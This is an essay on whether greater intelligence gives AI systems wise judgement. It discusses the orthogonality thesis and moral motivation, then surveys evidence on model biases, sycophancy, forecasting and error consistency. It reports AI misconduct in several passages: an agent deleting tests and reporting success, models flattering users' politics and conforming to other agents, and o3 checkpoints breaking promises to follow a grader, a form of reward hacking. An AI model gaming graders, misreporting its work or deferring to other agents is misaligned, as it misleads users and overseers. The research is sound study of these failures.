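### What the orthogonality thesis claims

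Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it wants for its own sake. He imagined a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might also seek money and electricity, but only to make more paperclips. He called his claim the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible mind at nearly every point.

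The reasoning is short:

1. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill can serve any end, just as a good map is as useful to a burglar as to an ambulance driver.
3. So having more of it does not commit a mind to one end over another.

Bostrom separates intelligence in this sense from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible aims. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan brilliantly whether or not he is rational.

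The thesis allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so it does not imply that intelligent machines will probably have bad goals, or that designers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, complains that people defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile machines are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that skill at finding means "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals.

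Much of wisdom concerns means and self-knowledge, which the thesis does not cover. A paperclip machine would benefit from knowing the limits of its knowledge, because it would waste steel if it overestimated its abilities. It would also benefit from considering several outcomes, expecting circumstances to change and understanding how people see things. These are four of the six things that Grossmann's raters look for in wise reasoning. The machine would look for compromise only while that produced more paperclips. It would have most of a wise person's skills but no concern for anyone, which would make it an extreme case of what Aristotle called cleverness.

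In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Edward Chang (2026) argues that wisdom is more than a high degree of intelligence. He is responding to the view that a sufficiently intelligent system will consider the long term, other people and irreversible losses, because these affect its success at almost any goal. Chang replies that intelligence is used to pursue a given goal, whereas wisdom involves judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. In one of his examples, a programming agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests that would have revealed faults, then reports success.

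This example supports Chang's argument less well than the paperclip machine does. The owner never wanted to lose the tests, and if the agent did not realise this, a more intelligent one might have done. The example shows a failing separate from a lack of intelligence only if the agent knew what the owner wanted and aimed at something else, such as a tidy appearance.

### Whether a machine would revise its goals

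Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they warn that such a machine would escape human control, they mean a mind that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every field. When they argue that it could have any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to reach a goal. But a mind of the first kind would also exceed ours in ethics. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from doing the same.

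The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the machine can compare goals only by the standard of its present goal. If the paperclip machine considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first machine would agree because that would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly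 any level of intelligence in every environment.

Häggström's answer works well for a machine with one precise goal. But he himself suggests that people revise their aims partly because they do not know exactly what those aims are, and a machine with several vague and conflicting aims might also revise them. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that an intelligent mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

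### Moral truths, and whether knowing them is enough

The most ambitious argument for expecting good aims from intelligent machines has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, a view called moral realism.
2. A good enough reasoner can discover these truths.
3. Anyone who knows them is moved to act on them.

If all three hold, a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally. Häggström calls the combination a "tall order", but *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree on them.

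In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog defends the second premise. People know many things that they cannot verify directly, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophy, so this knowledge seems to be a by-product of a general ability to reason. Machines might acquire it in the same way. The blogger sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that answers important moral questions correctly. But the essay also mentions a serious difficulty, that reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with one another. Someone who reasons perfectly from bad moral assumptions could reach consistent but bad conclusions.

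Even a machine that found the truth might not care about it. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to write the best ethics papers in the world. But if it wants only paperclips, knowing that it ought to spare people gives it no reason to do so.

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, reject this gap between knowing and caring. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains their view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a little motivation to act on it. If a man says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal, they conclude that he does not really judge it wrong.

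Bostrom notes that a stronger desire could override a weak moral motivation. Many internalists also claim that moral judgement is linked to motivation only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung's main reply is that even the strongest internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how anyone will behave. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could argue superbly about right and wrong and be completely unmoved, but they deny that she means what she says. Similarly, if a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that its declaration was insincere, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

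The reply leaves defenders of the argument with a dilemma. If moral knowledge includes caring, intelligence may not be enough to acquire it, which puts the second premise in doubt. If moral knowledge does not include caring, the third premise is in doubt instead. Calling the paperclip machine "not truly intelligent" would help no more than saying so of Paulos, because the machine would still behave the same way.

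Philosophers disagree about the premises too. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% did the same for internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

If the argument did succeed, the machine would do what is right, which might not be what people want. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are inefficient at this, so a moral superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

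### Whether good aims come with intelligence in practice

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest case. According to Dung, he suggests that learning to notice morally relevant facts and learning to notice other facts depend on each other. A system that learned about the world in general would then usually, though not necessarily, learn to respond to moral considerations too. This is like the looser version of the guarantee, that intelligence strongly predicts good judgement.

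In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger whatever their moral insight. The Nuremberg defendants scored well above average on intelligence tests, although neither they nor the scientists are a fair sample.

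*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may be true of animals, but engineers do not have to build machines that way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward chosen by its designers. Dung notes that designers can choose almost any reward, and that game-playing systems sometimes collect points by moving in circles instead of playing. He acknowledges that it is still an open question whether designers could produce the full range of human abilities from any reward they liked.

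Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting human writing, so they absorb a great deal of human moral thinking. If a model behaves decently, that may be largely due to the text it learned from and how its makers trained it afterwards. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which intelligence might lead to benevolence and found them insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design.

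### The proposal for wise machines

In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Samuel Johnson, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Yoshua Bengio, Igor Grossmann and seven others address the part of wisdom that the orthogonality thesis does not cover. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for "intractable" problems, which analysis alone cannot solve. A problem can be intractable in several ways.

| What defeats analysis | Example |
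|---|---|
| The values at stake share no common scale | Choosing between a better job and living near one's parents |
| The outcome will change what the person wants | Deciding whether to have a child |
| Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Choosing a career that a new technology may transform |
| Tiny differences have large effects | Predicting the weather on a wedding day months ahead |
| The underlying pattern keeps changing | Setting next year's rent from prices ten years ago |
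| The situation is far outside experience | Treating a disease that no doctor has seen before |
| The calculation would take too long | Finding the best of billions of possible timetables |

People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, each of which suggests an answer. These include rules of thumb, stories about what caused what, and formal procedures such as a doctor's risk score. But these strategies conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but neither indicates when to follow it.

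Choosing between strategies takes metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. People use it to find the information a strategy needs, decide between strategies that disagree, and check whether the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She realises that she does not understand the symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She then considers whether his experience applies to this unusual case, decides that it does, and accepts his view. She needed more than medical knowledge to recognise when to stop relying on that knowledge. Stanovich similarly distinguishes noticing that an intuition needs checking from being able to work out the right answer.

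Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weak at this second kind of strategy. They cite research in which language models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They give two reasons to expect the weakness to last. Training usually rewards a model for its answers, not for how it reached them, and a model produces text one small piece at a time, based on the text so far, without explicitly planning ahead.

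The first reason is the better one. A model that writes out its reasoning can read it back and correct it, which gives it some of the feedback its design otherwise lacks. Johnson and colleagues describe this technique themselves and accept that models have rudimentary metacognition. In addition, most of the failures they cite come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and models have changed a great deal since.

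One proposal for testing machines for wisdom starts with the social dilemmas that psychologists give to people. Because models may have been trained on the published versions, researchers would have to write new, detailed ones. Human experts would score the machines' reasoning, or other models would if their scores agreed with the experts'. Some dilemmas would concern the machine's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

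They suggest training a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, and then to carry it out. Alternatively, trainers could reward the model only when both the strategy and the answer are right. If training is not enough, engineers could add checkpoints where the model pauses if its confidence is low, or a separate model to check the first model's reasoning for contradictions.

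### Whether wisdom would make machines safer

The case that wisdom would help with everyday failures is convincing. For example, a tax advice program that can detect when a question is beyond its ability can send the user to an accountant. Johnson and colleagues also hope wisdom would help prevent catastrophe. Designers usually try to give machines the right values, but people disagree about values, and today's values may be mistaken. Johnson and colleagues would rather give machines the right strategies, such as preferring to do nothing when an action would be harmful by one of several competing standards.

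Strategies cannot fully replace aims. Doing nothing can be harmful, as when a doctor withholds a risky treatment from a dying patient, and a machine would have to care about the patient to see the problem. Johnson and colleagues reply in part that people with wiser metacognition tend to care more about the common good, so wise machines might too. But people have similar brains and mostly grow up depending on one another, and Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine would share the resulting motives. A machine powerful enough to do without partners would also have weaker selfish reasons to cooperate.

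In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs wisdom from its human parents. The comparison assumes the disputed point that AI would come to care about people, as a child genius normally does while growing up.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that wise AI "must surely be preferable to folly". This is true of a machine with good or harmless aims, but if its aims were harmful, a foolish machine would be safer because people could outwit it more easily. The safety of a wise machine therefore depends heavily on what it is humble about. A machine that doubts whether its designers gave it the right goal has a reason to let them correct it, while one that doubts only its factual beliefs will check them and pursue the same goal more effectively. Johnson and colleagues recognise part of this risk when they ask whether people could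 use wise AI for malicious ends. They defend their plan as better than building ever more capable machines without wisdom, and do not claim that it is safer than stopping.

Chang proposes a separate layer of controls to examine each goal before the system acts on it, rather than relying on the machine's own wisdom. The layer would check how far ahead the system has looked, whom it has considered and what it could not undo, and would refer hard cases to people. This could have stopped the programming agent from deleting the tests. But Kant's regress applies too, because something still has to judge whether a particular deletion is a serious loss or ordinary tidying. Chang leaves the formal details and the testing of his design to later work.

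### When training rewards the appearance of wisdom

Researchers can score a forecast against what happens, and the Brier score penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. There is no such score for advice about a family quarrel, so trainers have to rely on somebody's opinion of whether the advice was wise. Johnson and colleagues warn that an answer "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons".

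Suppose trainers ask a model 100 questions, of which it can reliably answer 50, and give it a point whenever it admits doubt. A model that admits doubt only where it should will earn 50 points, while one that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer will earn 100, so training will favour the second. If the trainers know which questions the model can answer, they can deduct a point for each needless doubt, which leaves the first model with 50 points and the second with none. However, they usually do not know this for intractable problems. Chang describes the related danger that a system trained to win approval may learn sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear.

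Rewarding the right strategy along with the right answer would help only if trainers could see which strategy the model used. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations often do not match the reasoning behind their answers. A model could therefore learn to name the wise strategy without following it.

Researchers who test moral reasoning face the same difficulty. Julia Haas and colleagues call it the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. An imitation may fail in situations unlike those it learned from, which are the ones where people most need wisdom. This is a reason to doubt that a perfect imitation of wise advice would be as useful as the real thing. The University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes Haas and colleagues' view that competence is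 likely to be the best evidence that a system will behave reliably on a large scale.

Better tests can reduce the problem. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain that most tests highlight the morally important facts in each scenario and score only the verdict. Stanovich similarly complains that test questions make it obvious what to think about. Kilov and colleagues instead score whether a model finds the relevant facts, weighs them, gives reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when information is missing. However, MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that tests define moral competence differently and reach different conclusions about what models can do.

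Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to deal with the lack of an answer key. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best systems in each generation grade the next. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But if the philosophers mistake eloquence for insight, later graders may inherit the error. In the second, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with known answers, and trust that one on the rest. This would reward honest reasoning about facts, but a clever machine with bad aims could pass the test as easily as one with good aims.

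### The hope for wise advisers

Some writers hope machines will help people judge better. Price and Vold, writing for the University of Cambridge, want machines that are "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could understand right and wrong better than we do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even if AI failed to find the right answers to moral questions, it would probably come closer than humans do.

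Research on Solomon's paradox gives this hope some support. People reason more wisely about other people's troubles than about their own, and a machine has no stake in its user's quarrels. Suppose a man is furious that his brother won't help pay for their father's care. A machine adviser could ask whether the brother can afford it, or how the man would see the dispute if it were someone else's. A friend could ask the same questions, but might be busy or have already taken a side.

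But the machine will usually have only the angry man's account, and if its makers trained it to please, it may agree with him. It may also lack a settled view of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Haas and colleagues' warning that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. If two brothers consulted the same model separately, each might come away sure he was right.

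People may trust moral advice from AI models too readily. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) cites studies in which people rated models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones, and warns that people tend to credit models with moral expertise. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say that models already serve as moral advisers, but that existing tests mostly check whether the models agree with human judgements.

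Good advice could also do harm if people stopped practising judgement for themselves. Kant thought judgement could only be practised, not taught, and complained of guardians who keep people too timid to think. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* contrasts Bostrom's hope with the view that ethics is a work in progress that no machine could complete for us. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether wise AI would strengthen or weaken human wisdom.

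The effect probably depends on what the adviser does. If it tells the angry man to forgive his brother, he may settle this dispute without learning how to handle the next one. If it asks how things look to his brother and leaves the decision to him, he gets some practice at deciding for himself. But a company that trains its adviser on users' ratings may find that many users prefer a quick answer.

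## How well capable language models judge

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program or another model, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Models trained in this way can now do mathematics at the highest level. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model, Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model also solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last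 Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems across many fields, these models are highly intelligent, which makes them a good test of whether intelligence brings sound judgement.

Their practical work is much less even. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on it and on many other tests, including these:

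| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard academic questions, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Operating a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2 met the professional standard more than twice as often as Fable 5.1, so greater capability helped. Fable 5.2 still missed that standard on nearly three projects in five. Some of those failures may have little to do with judgement, since a model can understand what a client wants but be unable to draw it.

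METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar contrast. It rated Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A mathematician can try 1,000 arguments and succeed with one, because a checker can reject the other 999, but a freelancer who produces 1,000 designs still has to decide which one the client needs.

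### Whether human biases shrink

Models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human biases along with human knowledge. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. They collected more than 2.8 million multiple-choice answers from 45 models, which gave the answer a biased person would give in 17.8 to 57.3% of instances. A model choosing at random would also pick the biased answer some of the time, so these percentages do not show how strong the biases are.

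*CogBias* (2026) tested three models on four families of bias and found all four in every model. Biases of judgement moved the answers by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, while the layout of the question mattered far more. In one family, between 30 and 66% of choices depended on the order of the material, and in another the models picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time. Instructions designed to reduce bias did not work reliably, and neither does warning people about their biases. The instructions greatly weakened the models' preference for options in a particular position, but they made almost no difference to the order effects and slightly lowered accuracy on the judgement problems.

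The clearest comparison of weaker and stronger models concerns response bias, a general lean towards one end of the answer scale whatever the question asks. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to personality questionnaires, and found that response bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people but 81 to 90% of the differences between models. Across 46 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models had slightly less response bias, but the correlations with size, between −0.14 and −0.25, were not statistically significant. With only 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest real improvement. Models that scored higher on other measures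 of capability did have less bias, but even the most capable remained outside the human range.

### Giving way to users and to other agents

A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer just because a user objects to it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's safety tests, describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than the earlier Sonnet 4.6. This improvement came with slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. The more capable Opus and Mythos models did better than Sonnet 5 on alignment overall.

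It is hard to tell how much of this progress comes from capability, because developers also change how they train each new model. One result suggests that capability is not essential. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of another Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on a test of honesty under pressure. The best earlier Claude models got the same score, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

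Models also conform to one another's answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts Asch's experiment by showing a model a multiple-choice question followed by seven identical wrong answers from "previous participants". The model must then answer without writing out any reasoning. The study compares the results with those of Asch's subjects, who conformed about a third of the time, and then varies what the model is told about who the other participants are.

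*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models tested conformed to some extent. How much they conformed depended mainly on which wrong answer the others gave. Models switched readily to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to one far from it. Ten other participants usually had no more influence than five, and often had less. The danger is that somebody could use just a few other agents to lead a model far from its original answer in small, plausible steps.

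A model is sometimes right to give way to a majority. Suppose it is 80% sure that the answer is B, with the remaining 20% divided equally among A, C and D, and seven others all answer C. If each of the seven is right 60% of the time and they reached their answers independently, the chance that C is correct is over 99.9%, and the model ought to switch. If the seven are copies of one program that always make the same mistakes, their agreement should count as a single opinion, and B is still the best answer, with a probability of about 65%. A model with good judgement would therefore give much more weight to where the other answers came from than to how many there were.

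The model's switch to the wrong answer is less like human conformity than it seems. Asch's subjects could see the right line and risked looking foolish in front of a roomful of strangers, and Bonhoeffer described people who gave up an independence they had once had. The model has no standing in the group to protect. It receives the seven answers as text, in the same form as the question, and training has taught it to produce text that fits what came before. If someone asks the question again in a fresh conversation, without the seven answers, the model will usually give its original answer. It may never have had a settled position to give up, but that doesn't help the user who relied on the wrong answer.

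### Political identity

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates three ways a political identity or opinion can influence a model: the user may mention belonging to a political group, the user may state an opinion, or the model's instructions may tell it to play a political character. For the identities, the study uses nine American political types from the Pew Research Center, arranged from left to right.

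*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether how users identify on one issue affects a model's answers on another. Users presented themselves as more or less pro-life or pro-choice in conversations about abortion, then asked about gun control. The study scored each reply from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control). xAI's Grok averaged 3.08 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for every other group, including the strongly pro-choice. Grok thus adjusted its answers to the politics it could infer from users' views on abortion, but only for strongly pro-life users. GPT's averages differed by less than 0.2 points, Gemma refused every question about guns, and the remaining systems showed no relationship between users' views on abortion and the answers they received.

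Grok's answers look more like flattery or stereotyping than motivated reasoning. Gun policy is partly a matter of values, so a reply that leans towards gun rights is not an error. The political views were also the user's, not the model's. A closer test would be to tell a model it is conservative or liberal, then show it Kahan's table about gun bans, which has a correct answer. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) is part of this line of work, which tests language models with experiments designed for people.

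Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A person who misreads the table because of party loyalty wants one answer to be true, but a model told to play a loyal partisan may misread it because the role calls for it. Researchers could check by giving the model the same table without the role. If it then read the numbers correctly, the role would have kept it from using a skill it still had. Kahan suspected a similar failure in numerate partisans, though the model's failure would not require a wish to belong to a group.

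### Whether models know what they do not know

*Honesty & Hallucinations* compares Claude Mythos Preview with the best earlier Claude model on each of several tests. The first two tests measure knowledge, and the others measure whether the model detects something wrong or missing.

| What the test counts | Best earlier model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 100 hard questions | about 41% | 60.1% |
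| Correct answers to short factual questions | about 46% | 70.2% |
| Honest replies to questions with a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honest replies when the model lacks a tool it needs | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Honest replies when information is missing | 80.8% | 93.8% |

The last two rows show a real improvement in judgement. Earlier models often wrote out the results of a computer command as if they had run it, when they had no way to run commands. Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Failures of this kind fell from 38 to 15 in every 100, and failures over missing information fell from 19 to 6. Failures on false premises fell only from 24 to 20. A model can check whether it has a tool, but to catch a false premise it has to question what the user has taken for granted.

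A model that knows more is not necessarily better at admitting what it doesn't know. For example, one hypothetical model might answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guess wrongly at the other 30, while another answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and says it doesn't know the remaining 40. The first knows more, but 30% of its answers are false, compared with 17% of the second's 60 answers. The second may be the better adviser for a user who cannot check the answers.

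Models are also poor at judging how good their own ideas are. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on research problems in biology and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without it. Graders estimated that the biology reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce unaided, compared with 8.4 for those written with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet "like previous models", Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

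### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting offers the clearest evidence that capability has improved judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares how accurately models and superforecasters estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for Grok 4.20 a year later. Superforecasters were then still 0.017 points ahead of the best models. Models had already overtaken ordinary people, whose median forecast dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

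By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. On questions about statistical series such as economic data, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

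Scores on the market questions may overstate the models' forecasting ability. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how they would have scored by repeating it. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore look about as good as an elite forecaster. This problem does not affect the questions about statistical series.

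Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving models with superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round of predictions.

A competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of leading bots against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

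| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but the summer difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks models are close to the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had publicly written that models could not compete.

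Programs have two advantages in forecasting that they don't have when giving advice about a family quarrel. First, they can easily do the tedious work of searching the news every day and looking up how often similar events have happened. This helps because the best predictor of accuracy in Mellers's tournament was how often people revised their forecasts, and most people seldom did. Second, developers can compare forecasts with what happened, so they can tell which changes to a system improve it.

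### Whether errors become more consistent

A judge who always makes the same mistake differs from one whose mistakes are unpredictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind models make by running the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that outputs 14 every time has an error of 4² = 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 16 the other half averages 12, so its squared bias is 2² = 4. Each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 4² = 16 and the total error is 20. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 16/20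 = 0.8 for the second. They used a related formula for multiple-choice questions, where there is no numerical distance between answers.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about how an AI should behave, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Long reasoning might only be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

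Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. They seem to have learned the goal sooner than how to pursue it reliably over many steps.

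Higher error-incoherence doesn't mean more errors. If a larger model cuts total error from 20 to 10 and variance from 10 to 7, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct, at least when the task is to answer a question. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can't help when an agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting a customer's files. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as in Bostrom's example of the paperclip machine. Their evidence covers models from 2025 and tasks where training had aimed at the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate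 as models improve.

### What training on rewards teaches

Training with a grader carries that risk, because the grader may not reward what developers want. A model can earn a high score by doing the task as they intended or by working out what the grader will approve. When both approaches lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model is using.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise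 to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader in both cases. It was honest when the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the documents, the company's leaders wanted the task finished. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning, so it had not overlooked the conflict. It behaved as if whatever would score well was right, much like the manager in Alvesson and Spicer's example who equated what is right with what the boss wants.

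The same shift appeared in choices of no moral importance. When documents implied that users preferred one style of code and the grader another, later versions chose the grader's style more often on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Their choices between users and developers, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see a note that the grader rewarded even ones, and it gave an even number.

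OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results show what capability training can do by itself, not how the released o3 behaves. Rewarding the wrong behaviour made the problem worse in a different model, gpt-oss-120b. Its behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, and 86 points after researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

This is a harder problem than ordinary bias for the claim that intelligence guarantees sound judgement, because the later versions had received more of the training that makes models capable. They could work out what their developers wanted and used that ability when it mattered, but for a different aim. Højmark and colleagues expect further training of this kind to increase the tendency, because working out what a grader wants helps with almost any task.

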